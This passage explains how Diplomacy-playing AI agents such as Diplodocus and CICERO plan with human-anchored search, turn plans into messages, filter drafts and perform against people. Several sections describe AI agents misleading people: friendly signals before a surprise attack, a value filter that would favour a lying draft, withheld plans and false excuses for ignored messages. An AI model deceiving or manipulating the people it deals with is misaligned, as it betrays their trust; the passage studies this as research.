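Every player's Q depends on what the others do, so piKL repeats the calculation and averages the results. After round t, the prediction is:

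π^t = ((t − 1)/t) × π^(t−1) + (1/t) × π_Δ^t

where π_Δ^t is the policy just calculated. If the first three rounds gave a move an average probability of 30% and the fourth gives it 50%, the new prediction is 35%. Averaging keeps the predictions from swinging back and forth as each player responds to the others. Jacob and colleagues proved that a version of this procedure leads to an equilibrium in which no player could gain by changing policy, once the penalty is counted.

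The anchor also helps players settle on the same plan. In the attack on Bohemia, suppose that human players in these positions have Austria attack and Italy support it, each with a probability of 80%. If a successful attack is worth 0.1 to each player, whoever makes it, and λ is 0.1, piKL raises both probabilities to about 90%. This makes the human convention more reliable, whereas self-play without an anchor could have settled on either country as the attacker.

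Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on 226 human games of no-press Diplomacy. With λ = 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as well as the imitation agent did, and scored 1.4 times as much as that agent when playing against six imitation agents. With λ = 0.001, it predicted people's orders better than the same search without a penalty and scored about 5% more. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

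In a mixed pool of eight programs, the version with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for a similar program without the penalty. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The experiments also involved no human opponents, and a program that predicts people's moves well may still cooperate with them poorly.

### Different kinds of player

With a single λ, piKL models every player as equally attached to human habits. A variant called DiL-piKL draws λ from a probability distribution in each round. High values represent players who stick closely to usual play, and low values represent players who look harder for the best move. If the three values in the table above were equally likely, the predicted probability of the second move would be 52%. Using several values lets the program prepare for strong opponents while still allowing for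 ordinary human mistakes.

Bakhtin and colleagues used DiL-piKL in their no-press agent, Diplodocus. After the first turn, Diplodocus assumes each player's λ is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. It chooses its own move with the lowest value, so it can respond to human habits without copying them. On the first turn, all the values are higher, which makes its openings more varied and more human.

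Diplodocus trained through self-play much as DORA did, but it chose moves with DiL-piKL and kept a fixed human anchor. Of its two versions, Diplodocus-Low trained with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) used a similar method in Hanabi, with different λ values representing people of different skill. It also kept the anchor fixed so that repeated training would not move the agents away from human conventions.

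### Diplodocus against people

To test Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues organised a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. They received an hourly wage rather than prizes, which might have encouraged them to collude. Games ended at a random time, usually between 1909 and 1912, so nobody knew which turn would be the last.

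DORA and BRBot took part along with the two versions of Diplodocus. BRBot had learned the best response to a pure imitation policy. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which adjust for the strength of the opponents and here also for the country played.

| Participant | Rank | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% | 6% | 13 |
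| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3% | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than any person who played more than two games, but the gap between Diplodocus and the best people is far too small to show which was better, as Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge. Diplodocus-High averaged 14 points more than DORA, a gap nearly three times its standard error and so unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is also far too small to show which was better, although Diplodocus did much better in a separate test against other programs (28% to 29%, compared with 18%).

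The contractor also mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so tournament games too early. The researchers corrected this when they noticed it.

All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version and why. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". One rated Diplodocus-High's ability to cooperate as low and another rated it very strong. Each expert reviewed different games, seven from each program, so the quality of cooperation may have varied from game to game.

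### How much human data an anchor needs

Diplomacy has a large archive of human games, but many other activities do not. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much data an anchor needs for driving, where each driver wants to reach a destination but has to coordinate with others. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, they combined a huge amount of simulated self-play with a penalty for departing from recorded human driving. They then placed the trained driver among cars that followed recorded human routes:

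| Human driving data | Collisions caused by the program | Drives that left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of data was enough for most of the reduction in collisions, though the program left the road more often than it did without an anchor. The recorded cars could not react to the program, so the test measured how well it fitted in with human driving but not how people would respond to it.

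An anchor can also help train a language model. *DipLLM* used DipNet as the anchor for piKL, which produced training examples for a model that chooses orders one unit at a time. The resulting agent was trained on an estimated 1.5% as much data as CICERO's policy and outperformed it in no-press games. However, it played only against programs, and *The Convention Gap* points out that such results do not necessarily predict how well a program cooperates with people.

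### Friendly moves before an attack

The expert player Markus Zijlstra describes several games with Diplodocus in *AI Finds A Way*. When it played Germany, which usually relies on armies, it built fleets and attacked Scandinavia. This left its border with France weak, but most French players didn't attack because they saw no threat in a German navy. In another game, it played England and abandoned its entire homeland, the only place it could build new units. It later fought its way back and finished in a very strong position.

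In a third game, Diplodocus was Italy and Zijlstra was Austria. Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centres early, which no-press players often treat as an act of war. But it then built two fleets and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units in holding their positions. The support had no tactical purpose, and Zijlstra took it to mean "I want to work with you". When Zijlstra started cooperating and left Austria a little exposed, Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack".

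Diplodocus's moves gave Zijlstra a false belief about what it would do next, and it gained from that belief. Diplodocus had made no statement, so this was not a lie, but it shows that a program can mislead people without using language. Deception in the strict sense has to be systematic, and a single game doesn't show that. In the blind reviews, however, one expert complained that BRBot signalled friendship to every other player and still attacked when it had the chance.

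Diplodocus may not have planned the attack when it made its friendly moves. It calculates a new policy each turn, and its earlier signals don't bind it. One reviewer noticed that Diplodocus-Low seemed to reassess its alliances every turn, sometimes before its efforts to build them had worked. Like the deviators in DeepMind's contract experiments, it could stop cooperating without having planned to from the start.

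The human anchor doesn't prevent this, because it penalises moves that are unusual for people, and human players often signal friendship and attack later. Apart from that penalty, the training rewarded only the score, so it didn't discourage misleading signals that people commonly use and that work.

*AI Finds A Way* attributes the riskier strategies to the same pursuit of a high average score, while people often give more weight to the worst possible outcome. When under attack, Zijlstra now fights for Scandinavia or Iberia more often instead of defending the home centres, but still won't play Diplodocus's full German opening, which depends too heavily on France's cooperation.

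### How CICERO plans around conversations

In full Diplomacy, a planner must also account for what the players have told each other. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* how CICERO does this. Its anchor policy comes from a model that reads CICERO's conversations as well as the board and recent moves. If England promises to retreat, the anchor policy gives a retreat a higher probability. piKL then lowers that probability if England would gain by breaking its word. CICERO doesn't separately judge whether the promise is honest.

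In one example, CICERO plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees to withdraw, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that it will and pulls back its own fleet and armies. If England replies that it cannot trust France, CICERO predicts a roughly 90% chance of an attack and prepares to defend itself. If England agrees but also asks France to vacate two other provinces, CICERO moves its fleet away but keeps its armies in place, because moving them would leave it too vulnerable.

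Conversations in Diplomacy are private, so CICERO must not predict moves as if every player had read the messages it has. If Italy and Austria secretly plan an attack on France, the prediction for France should not include a defence against that plan. CICERO therefore runs DiL-piKL separately with each of the other six players, using only its conversation with that player. Each calculation takes 256 rounds and considers up to 35 moves per player. A faster network that ignores dialogue supplies the moves of the remaining five players.

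λ ranges from 0.001 to 0.3 for these predictions. CICERO increases all the values when the game's outcome is especially uncertain, because people seem to pay less attention to small differences in such positions. It also multiplies them by ten on the first turn.

The separate predictions miss deals between other players. Suppose CICERO expects Germany to support a French attack on either Ruhr or Munich, but cannot see which one they have agreed on. It predicts a 70% chance that Germany will support an attack on Ruhr and a 60% chance that France will attack Ruhr. If these choices were independent, the two players would choose the same province only 54% of the time.

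CICERO corrects for this by sampling 1,000 combinations of the other players' moves. It gives each combination a weight equal to its probability under a policy that includes coordination, divided by the probability it would have if the players in that policy acted independently. Suppose this makes the weight 1.8 for matching choices and 0.2 for the rest:

| Germany supports an attack on | France attacks | Before weighting | Weight | After weighting |
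|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr | Ruhr | 42% | 1.8 | 71% |
| Ruhr | Munich | 28% | 0.2 | 5% |
| Munich | Ruhr | 18% | 0.2 | 3% |
| Munich | Munich | 12% | 1.8 | 20% |

The two players now choose the same province about 91% of the time, and Ruhr is still the more likely target.

Finally, CICERO chooses its own move by maximising:

u_i(a) + λ ln τ_i(a), with λ = 0.003

This anchor is weak. In the example of the false message about Belgium, suppose the imitation model gives Belgium a probability of 85% and Norway 15%. The anchor then favors Belgium by only 0.003 × ln(85/15), or about half a percentage point of expected score. If Norway is better by more than that, CICERO moves to Norway. When two moves are almost equally good, the anchor makes CICERO prefer the one that fits its conversations.

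All these calculations depend on CICERO's value function, which it learned through self-play. Simulating conversations in millions of training positions would have cost too much, so the researchers used a shared anchor. This is a single policy τ(a) for the combined moves of all seven players, learned from human games. If human allies often attack and support together, the shared anchor gives those combinations a high probability, even though it never sees the messages behind them. The method, called CoShar piKL, gives a combination a probability proportional to:

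τ(a) × exp(Σ_i Q_i(a_i)/λ)

With 35 possible moves for each player, there are more than 64 billion combinations, so the researchers used an approximation based on samples. They compared the new value function with one trained by the method used for Diplodocus, which assumes that players act independently. Against six agents that coordinated their moves, the new one scored 55% and the older one 47%. Against agents that acted independently, the new one scored 22% and the older one 26%.

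CICERO considered how its conversations would affect the players' moves in the current turn, but not how they would affect its relationships later in the game.

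## How CICERO turned plans into messages

CICERO's planner worked with orders, such as moving an army from Vienna to Bohemia, and a separate language model wrote the messages to human players. Bakhtin and colleagues controlled this model with an intent, a set of planned moves for CICERO and for the player it was writing to.

Suppose CICERO is Austria in the earlier deal with Italy. It has asked Italy to support its move into Bohemia, and Italy has asked for help taking Bulgaria in return. CICERO predicts what every player will do, given the board and its conversations, and uses piKL to choose its own orders, which now include supporting Italy's attack on Bulgaria. It adds the orders it would like Italy to give, and the language model drafts several replies that fit the whole plan. Filters then remove drafts that make no sense, contradict the plan or would hurt CICERO. In the researchers'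 illustration, Italy receives the reply "Sure thing! I have ordered SER to support GRE to BUL."

### The language model and its training

The language model had 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* points out that this was small even for 2022, since GPT-3 had 175 billion two years earlier. The model first learned from general internet text by restoring damaged passages. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained it on games from webDiplomacy.net. The site supplied 125,261 games, 40,408 of which contained a total of about 12.9 million messages. It first removed personal information with an automatic method, which missed nothing in 100 games that people had also redacted by hand.

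During this second stage, the model learned to predict each message one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For a message y, the training minimised

L = −Σ_k log p(y_k | x, z, y_1 … y_(k−1))

Here y_k is the k-th token, z is the intent, and x is the rest of the model's input. If a message has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the loss is −ln(0.08), or about 2.5. The loss falls as the model gives the real message a higher probability.

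The context x included the board, recent orders, the sender's conversations with all six other players, the time since the last message and the sender's skill on a scale from 1 to 5. During play, CICERO always set the skill to 5 so that the model would write like the top fifth of players. The model could read only 2,048 tokens at once. The team, posting on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, said this usually covered only a few turns of conversation.

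The first message of a game was a particular problem because the model had no earlier conversation whose style it could follow. So Brown and colleagues inserted two messages by expert players into the context, as if CICERO had already sent them to other countries. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of opening messages, evaluators preferred the ones written with these examples 73% of the time.

### Labelling messages with plans

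To learn how messages relate to plans, the model needed examples of both. The archive recorded what players wrote and which orders they finally gave, but not what they were planning when they wrote each message. Bakhtin and colleagues chose not to use the final orders as labels for those plans, because players sometimes lie and sometimes change their plans after a later message.

Such labels could have taught the model to lie. Suppose England promises to support France's army in moving from Belgium to Holland, but attacks Belgium instead. If the attack were the label, the model would learn that players who plan an attack write promises of support. If CICERO later planned to attack France, the model might write France a similar promise.

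The researchers instead defined a message's intent as the moves that its sender and recipient would most likely make if neither wrote anything more. They trained another network, the intent model, to predict these moves from the conversation. Before training it, they removed turns in which a player had probably lied. They used a dialogue model to estimate how likely somebody was to begin the next turn with an accusation such as "you lied to me last turn", and discarded the 5% of turns with the highest scores. This test could miss lies that players don't usually complain about.

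When labelling a message, the intent model read the conversation only up to that message. The researchers then added an invented exchange in which both players said they had entered the orders, so that the model would treat the proposal as agreed. They tested the labels on 194 messages that they had matched with orders by hand:

| Version of the intent model | Predictions containing the hand-labelled orders |
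|---|---|
| Basic model | 77% |
| First trained to write Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| With the invented agreement as well | 93% |
| With probable lies removed as well | 97% |

Removing probable lies improved the result by four percentage points, or about eight messages, so most of the gain came from the other two changes. The test used messages that refer to particular orders, such as a request to move from Munich to Burgundy, so it provides little evidence about vaguer messages, such as an offer of friendship.

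In one example from Brown and colleagues, Turkey plans to move a fleet from the Aegean Sea to the Ionian Sea with support from Austria's fleet in Greece. The accompanying message asks Austria for the support and explains that Turkey can't have Italy in the Aegean. The request follows directly from the plan, but the dialogue model had to learn to supply reasons like this one by itself.

### Choosing an intent during the game

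CICERO's half of the intent was always the set of orders it actually planned to give that turn. In Stanford's *Strategic Games*, a recorded lecture, the CICERO researcher Noam Brown gave a practical reason for this. The program's value function did not take conversations into account, so it could not compare the immediate gain from a lie with the later cost of losing a partner's trust. (Whether this rule made CICERO honest is a separate question.)

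For the recipient's half, CICERO considered only moves that the other player might really make and that people might really discuss. A move had to be at least a tenth as likely as the most likely move, both in the piKL prediction and in the prediction of a model that imitates the intents behind human messages. Of these moves, CICERO chose the one that was best for itself.

Suppose CICERO is Austria and has decided to attack Bohemia and support Italy into Bulgaria. The numbers below are invented:

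| Italy's possible orders | Probability under piKL | Probability as a topic of human messages | Austria's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support Austria into Bohemia, attack Bulgaria | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Hold in Tyrolia, attack Bulgaria | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| Attack Munich and Bulgaria | 19% | 4% | 22% |
| Support Austria into Bohemia, withdraw from Greece | 1% | 8% | 25% |

Austria would gain the most if Italy withdrew from Greece, but that would be a bad move for Italy, so piKL gives it a probability of only 1%, below the 5% cut-off. An attack on Munich fails the other test, which has a cut-off of 6%. CICERO therefore chooses the first row and asks Italy to support the move into Bohemia. If no move had passed both tests, CICERO would have used the one that people were most likely to discuss.

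The intent also contained moves for the next turn, so that the language model could write about future play. To save time, CICERO took these moves from the model that imitates human intents instead of planning them.

CICERO was designed to recalculate its intents whenever it sent or received a message, and it used the last calculation as its orders for the turn. The online games allowed only five minutes for talks, so the researchers took shortcuts. CICERO could reuse an intent for several messages if nobody had written to it in the meantime. A separate computer handled each conversation and restarted a draft only when that partner wrote. CICERO could therefore send Italy a message that didn't account for something Russia had just said.

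The program also had to decide when to write. A network trained on human games predicted whether a player in CICERO's position would send another message. But average players write too little, and the top 5% sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn. Brown and colleagues therefore had CICERO try to write to everybody on each turn of the first two game years, and after that to any player whose units it needed for a planned joint move or attack.

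### How much the intents helped

Bakhtin and colleagues show how CICERO's messages change with its intent in a single position, where it plays England. The model asks France for support if the plan is to land an army in Belgium with French help, and offers support if the plan is to help France into Belgium.

To measure the effect, two expert players rated messages written for 126 positions by three versions of the model. The first version read only the conversation. The second also read the board and other information about the game, and the third, which CICERO used, read the intent as well. The experts saw the drafts before any filtering:

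| What the model read | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and game state | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, game state and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

Giving the model the game state helped most in making messages match the board. Adding the intent mainly helped messages match the plan, raising the number that did from 105 to 117 of the 126. The model that read only the conversation still matched the plan 76% of the time, perhaps because many messages don't mention any orders that could contradict it.

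The ratings have some weaknesses. Both experts belonged to the research team and had picked positions they found interesting. They didn't know which version had written each message, but they knew all of them came from a program. "High quality" meant notably good compared with an average human's message, and even the best version met that standard in fewer than four cases out of ten.

Bakhtin and colleagues credit the improvement to a division of labour. The planner finds legal and useful moves, so the language model only has to express them. In more recent agents, such as those in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, one general-purpose language model usually both chooses the orders and writes the messages.

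### Filtering out nonsense and contradictions

CICERO sent an average of 128 messages per game, and one absurd message could make it lose an ally. An absurd message could also lead to more of them, because the language model tends to imitate its earlier messages. The researchers therefore had the model write several drafts and used filters to reject the bad ones.

The first filter consisted of 16 classifiers, networks trained to tell real human messages from damaged ones. Brown and colleagues made the damaged messages by imitating the language model's usual mistakes. They swapped place names, so a suggestion to move to Paris became one to move to Picardy. They also removed parts of the conversation so the reply no longer made sense, or hid half the words of a message and let a weaker model guess them. Some classifiers specialised in wrong numbers, misplaced negatives such as "can't", or bad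 explanations after words such as "because".

A draft failed if any one of the classifiers was confident enough that it was nonsense. In a test on 362 messages, the classifiers together caught 83% of the nonsense. On the messages that the researchers used to set the thresholds, they caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all messages. Only 24% of the messages in that set were nonsense, so the classifiers must have rejected more than half of the sensible ones. These mistakes were acceptable because the model could write another draft. During the online games, the classifiers rejected 53% of drafts.

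The researchers compared message lengths before and after filtering to check whether such a strict filter left CICERO with only safe replies like "ok". The median length fell by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters, so the filter was not strongly biased against longer messages.

The second filter checked that a draft was consistent with CICERO's own planned orders. It used a model that predicts a player's moves from the conversation to estimate the probability of those orders with and without the draft, and rejected any draft that lowered the probability by more than half a percentage point. For example, suppose CICERO is playing Austria and plans to enter Bohemia, and the model gives this a probability of 60%. A draft saying that Austria will stay out of Bohemia might lower the probability to 20%, in which case the filter would reject it.

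In a test on 1,013 messages, experts found 20 that contradicted the plan. The filter caught 13 of these (65%) but also rejected about 240 of the others (24%), so nearly all the messages it rejected were consistent with the plan. An expert who reviewed its decisions in five other games still thought the result was better, since much of what it removed was "generic waffle".

Simpler rules caught repeated messages, rude language and runs of very short messages. Another rule blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", because human players often chat about things outside the game that CICERO had no information about.

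Some mistakes still got through. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) gives an example in which the program, playing Austria, asked Italy to move to Venice and later objected to the move. Italy, played by one of the researchers, replied that Austria had suggested it.

### Keeping an attack secret

CICERO's messages could accurately reveal plans it should have kept secret, because it gave the language model its entire plan, even when the plan was to attack the player it was writing to. Brown said in the Stanford lecture that the model "doesn't really know" that it shouldn't reveal this. In an early test, the model drafted a message to France that announced England's hostile intentions and continued: "You must be wiped from the board. Please provide a croissant."

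The value filter was the researchers' solution. It took eight drafts and estimated how the recipient would react to each one. To do this, it added the draft to the conversation, predicted the recipient's moves from the new conversation and improved the prediction with piKL. Because piKL considers the recipient's own interests, the filter did not assume that people would agree to an obviously bad request. The value of a draft m was then

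V(m) = Σ_b P(b | m) × u(a, b)

where a is the action CICERO plans, b is a possible action by the recipient, P(b | m) is its probability after the message, and u(a, b) is CICERO's expected score.

The filter rejected drafts only when the best and worst differed by at least 0.7 percentage points of expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, which happened about 15% of the time. It then removed the three worst drafts and chose at random among the other five. The researchers chose this method over always sending the highest-ranked draft because they wanted to prevent serious blunders without restricting the conversation too much.

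Suppose CICERO is England and plans to attack the French port of Brest. It expects a score of 22% if France leaves Brest unguarded and 14% if France guards it. The language model writes these eight drafts to begin the turn's conversation with France:

| Draft | Chance that France guards Brest | England's expected score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm attacking Brest this turn." | 95% | 14.4% | Removed by the value filter |
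| "Brest will be mine by autumn." | 90% | 14.8% | Removed by the value filter |
| "Please leave Brest open for me." | 80% | 15.6% | Removed by the value filter |
| "Hello, France!" | 40% | 18.8% | Too short for a first message |
| "How are you?" | 40% | 18.8% | Too short for a first message |
| "Is your internet slow today?" | 40% | 18.8% | Contains a blocked word |
| "Good luck with your nine fleets!" | 40% | 18.8% | Nonsense, since France has two fleets |
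| "My fleet won't go near Brest." | 10% | 21.2% | Contradicts England's plan |

No draft is left, so England says nothing and France gets no warning. The value filter alone could not have caused this, because it always leaves five of the eight drafts. If one of them had been a sensible question about Germany, CICERO could have sent that instead. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* also suggests CICERO stays silent when none of its drafts passes the filters, and Brown said the aim was to send either nothing or something much blander.

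The last draft is a lie, and it has the highest expected score. The value filter would have let it through, since it measures only how much a message helps CICERO. The truthful intent and the check for contradictions were meant to prevent such lies, but the check missed about a third of the contradictions in the researchers' test.

CICERO could also leave out part of its plan without relying on the value filter. In another example with England, the plan was to land an army in Norway and send a fleet into the Barents Sea against Russia. The language model's message to Germany described both moves, but its message to Russia was only a question about whether Russia would mind an army in Norway. The model had learned from the messages of human players, who have good reason to keep quiet about an attack.

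To test the value filter, experts compared messages it had kept with messages it had removed. When they had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time. Chance would have given 50%, so the filter helped, but its choices often differed from the experts'.

### What CICERO could not plan to say

Because CICERO did not model the long-term effects of its conversations, the value filter scored a message only by its effect on the current turn. If a message helped England take Brest but made France an enemy for the rest of the game, the score would reflect the gain of Brest but not the loss of France's trust. The filter would also undervalue a friendly message whose benefits came only several turns later.

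The intents could specify only moves, not whether to ask a question, share a secret or explain a decision. CICERO's messages sometimes did all these things, but only because the language model had learned to do so from people. The researchers considered intents that specified a tone or a third player's moves, but decided against them because they would have been harder to label in the training messages and harder for the planner to choose. Unusual combinations could also have led the language model to write worse messages.

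Short turns probably hid some of these weaknesses. The researchers originally wanted to test CICERO in games with 24-hour turns, but one such game can take months. Players in those games write longer messages and have more time to ask about a mistake, and CICERO might have made further mistakes when it tried to explain.

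## How well CICERO played and what its messages added

A player can do well at full Diplomacy by giving better orders than everyone else, by talking other players into helping, or both. The final score doesn't show how much each contributed. The simplest way to measure the effect of the messages would be to enter the same program in games with people, with and without its messages, and compare the scores. Meta never ran this test, so the evidence about CICERO's negotiating is less direct. MetaAI_Official explained that a silent player would probably frustrate people, who would then be unlikely to cooperate with it and would quickly recognise it as a program.

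### The 2022 league

CICERO played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, against 82 people whom Meta had not told about the program. Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO scored 25.8% on average, more than double its opponents' 12.4%.

These two figures express the same result, because the scores in a game add up to 100% and the other six players must therefore average (100 − 25.8)/6, or 12.4%. A better comparison is with 14.3%, the average for seven equally good players. CICERO scored 1.8 times that.

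Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In the no-press tournament with Diplodocus, the standard error over 50 games was four points. If scores varied as much in the league, the standard error over 40 games would be about 4.5 points, and CICERO's lead over 14.3% was about two and a half times that.

CICERO's rank among the players is less certain. Nine people had a higher average, but six of them had played only one game. These are the leading participants who played more than one:

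| Participant | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 35.1% | 11 |
| Second person | 30.4% | 4 |
| Third person | 27.5% | 2 |
| CICERO | 25.8% | 40 |
| Fourth person | 24.5% | 6 |

CICERO came fourth of the 46 participants in this group, which puts it in the top 10%. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it came second. The person in first place was nine points ahead, but 11 games are too few to show which was stronger.

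CICERO won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held as part of the league. Participants could enter up to six games, and only their best three counted, which favours people who play often and have uneven results. For example, a player who scored 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 0% would be ranked on an average of 30%, ahead of someone who scored 25% in each of three games. Only six participants played five or more games, so CICERO's first place adds little evidence of its skill beyond its 40-game average.

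The short turns probably helped CICERO too. A person had five minutes to write to six other players. Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds.

The league scores don't measure negotiation. Diplodocus averaged 27% against people in no-press games, so a program can score this well with orders alone, at least when nobody else can talk either. More direct evidence comes from the support orders in the league games. Bakhtin and colleagues compared the orders CICERO finally gave with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before any talks:

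| Average per game | Support for another player's move, or from another player, where the move took place | Support between players that changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO, before the turn's talks | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CICERO, after the talks | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Human players | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The talks added about one coordinated move every two games. Their full effect was probably larger, because the orders at the start of a turn already reflected earlier conversations, and the count leaves out agreements not to attack. People still coordinated about a third more moves than CICERO did.

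### Games with people who expected a program

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan and colleagues tested CICERO in 24 further games. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and warned them that a program would take part. Each game had two to four people, and copies of CICERO filled the other places. Players had ten minutes to talk each turn, and games usually ended after 14 movement turns. Before each turn's talks, the researchers asked people to enter their planned moves.

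CICERO won 20 of the 24 games, but it also had more chances to win because it held 99 of the 168 places and people held the other 69. If every place had been equally likely to win, CICERO would have won about 14 games, and 20 or more in only about one in a hundred such experiments. CICERO won from about 20% of its places, compared with 6% for people.

CICERO also finished with more supply centres on average than people did in all seven countries. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 against 1.0) and Turkey (6.9 against 1.1), and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9). Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people compete well with CICERO in countries that need careful coordination of armies and fleets, such as Italy. But each average comes from few games, and people played England only five times.

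These games put people at a disadvantage they did not have in the league, where one copy of CICERO played with six humans. Here, copies of CICERO usually outnumbered the people, and copies of one program may find it easier to work with each other. The results are strong evidence that CICERO played better than these opponents in these conditions, but they don't show whether its orders or its messages made the difference.

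### Could people tell which players were programs?

In the league, no message during a game suggested that anybody had noticed the program, and only one player mentioned a suspicion afterwards. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked their players to guess throughout the game which opponents were CICERO. They scored the guesses with the F-score, which combines precision (the share of players labelled as CICERO who really were) and recall (the share of CICERO's places that the player found):

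F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average F-score rose from 0.58 after the first movement turn to 0.81 at the end. People playing against CICERO for the first time reached 0.77. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that CICERO can no longer pass as human once people know that such programs exist.

The final score is less impressive than it looks because about two thirds of each person's opponents were CICERO. Labelling every opponent as a program would give a precision of about 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F-score of 0.8. The score may have risen from 0.58 because people learned to recognise CICERO, or partly because they became more willing to call any opponent a program. In the survey after the games, only 29% of responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs."

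### Measuring persuasion

Players who follow a suggestion may already have been planning the same move. In an example from *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), Turkey admits betraying Russia, offers a new alliance and suggests that Russia attack Moscow or Warsaw. Russia attacks both with Turkish support, and the paper classes this as successful persuasion. But Russia had asked Turkey to support an attack on Moscow during the same talks, so it may have wanted to attack there anyway.

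Wongkamjan and colleagues could check for this because they had recorded everyone's plans. They counted a player as persuaded only if another player suggested a move that was not in the player's original plan but appeared in the player's final orders. Suppose Germany plans to enter the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden instead. If Germany then moves to Sweden, England has persuaded it. For CICERO's original plans, the researchers used the intents that the program calculated for itself.

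To find the suggestions, they trained a program to translate messages into abstract meaning representation (AMR), a formal notation for who does what to whom. People and CICERO both tried to persuade somebody in about 8% of their messages, with these results:

| Sender | Recipient | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21.1% |
| CICERO | Human | 10.9% |
| Human | CICERO | 8.6% |
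| CICERO | CICERO | 7.0% |

People were therefore about twice as successful as CICERO at persuading other people. Judging from the number of messages, people made very roughly 180 attempts and CICERO made 560, so the ten-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, CICERO sent almost twice as many messages per place, so its total number of successes was closer to the human total than the percentages suggest.

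The detector's precision for persuasion was 0.81 and its recall was 0.72. If its error rates were the same for all senders, the corrected success rates would be about 12% for CICERO and 24% for people, which leaves the comparison unchanged. But the detector looked back only one message, so it missed agreements that players reached through longer discussions. If people negotiated this way more often than CICERO did, the true gap is wider.

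Other features of the test may have counted against CICERO. Meta had designed it to suggest moves that the recipient was already fairly likely to make. Such suggestions can help two players coordinate, but they don't persuade a recipient who already planned to make the move. People also knew that some of their opponents were programs and may have trusted them less. They suspected CICERO of lying more often than they suspected each other, although it broke fewer commitments. In 52% of survey responses, players disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for other players in general.

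The measure also leaves out persuasion that doesn't concern a particular move. Annotators who labelled 8,878 human utterances to train the AMR program found no intended game action in half of them. In *AI Finds A Way*, Zijlstra describes how CICERO sometimes stopped answering an ally who had rejected its plan, made a move the ally disliked, and opened the next turn with an excuse such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Players often accepted this and continued to cooperate, as long as CICERO didn't use the excuse on them repeatedly. The detector can't count such excuses because they don't suggest a move.

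### Changing what CICERO could say

Simulated games allow researchers to change a program's messages and leave everything else alone. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which seven copies of CICERO played each other. In every game, three copies chosen at random could send messages, and the other four could not. The researchers compared three conditions, with 60 games each:

- The three copies sent ordinary messages in English.
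- Only messages about actions in the game got through.
- The program sent random messages from old human games, matched to the countries and the year.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then estimated how the country and the type of message affected the final number of supply centres. Playing France instead of Russia, which ranked in the middle, added 2.8 centres (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best type of message, which was limited to actions in the game, added only 0.2 compared with random messages (interval −0.5 to 0.9). They took this as support for their view that CICERO's results depend on tactics.

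The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because all seven copies had the same tactical skill. It therefore compared the effect of messages with the luck of drawing a good country, not with the effect of better tactics. It also compared sensible messages with random ones, not with silence. The interval includes a benefit of up to 0.9 centres, nearly a fifth of the average player's 4.9.

Bakhtin and colleagues had compared messages with silence in their own simulations. They placed one altered program among six full copies of CICERO and ran 280 games for each version:

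| The one program | Average score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 14.3% | None (seven equal players) |
| CICERO, neither sending messages nor using those it received | 10.5% | 1.0% |
| CICERO, with a value function learned only from human games | 8.2% | 0.8% |
| Imitation agent, with messages but no planning | 4.5% | 0.5% |

CICERO scored nearly four points lower without its messages and about six points lower without the value function it had learned through self-play, although the difference between these two drops could be due to chance. The imitation agent, which could talk but copied human moves without planning, did much worse than the version of CICERO that ignored all messages. Messages and planning therefore both contributed to CICERO's performance, and planning alone was more useful than talk alone in these games.

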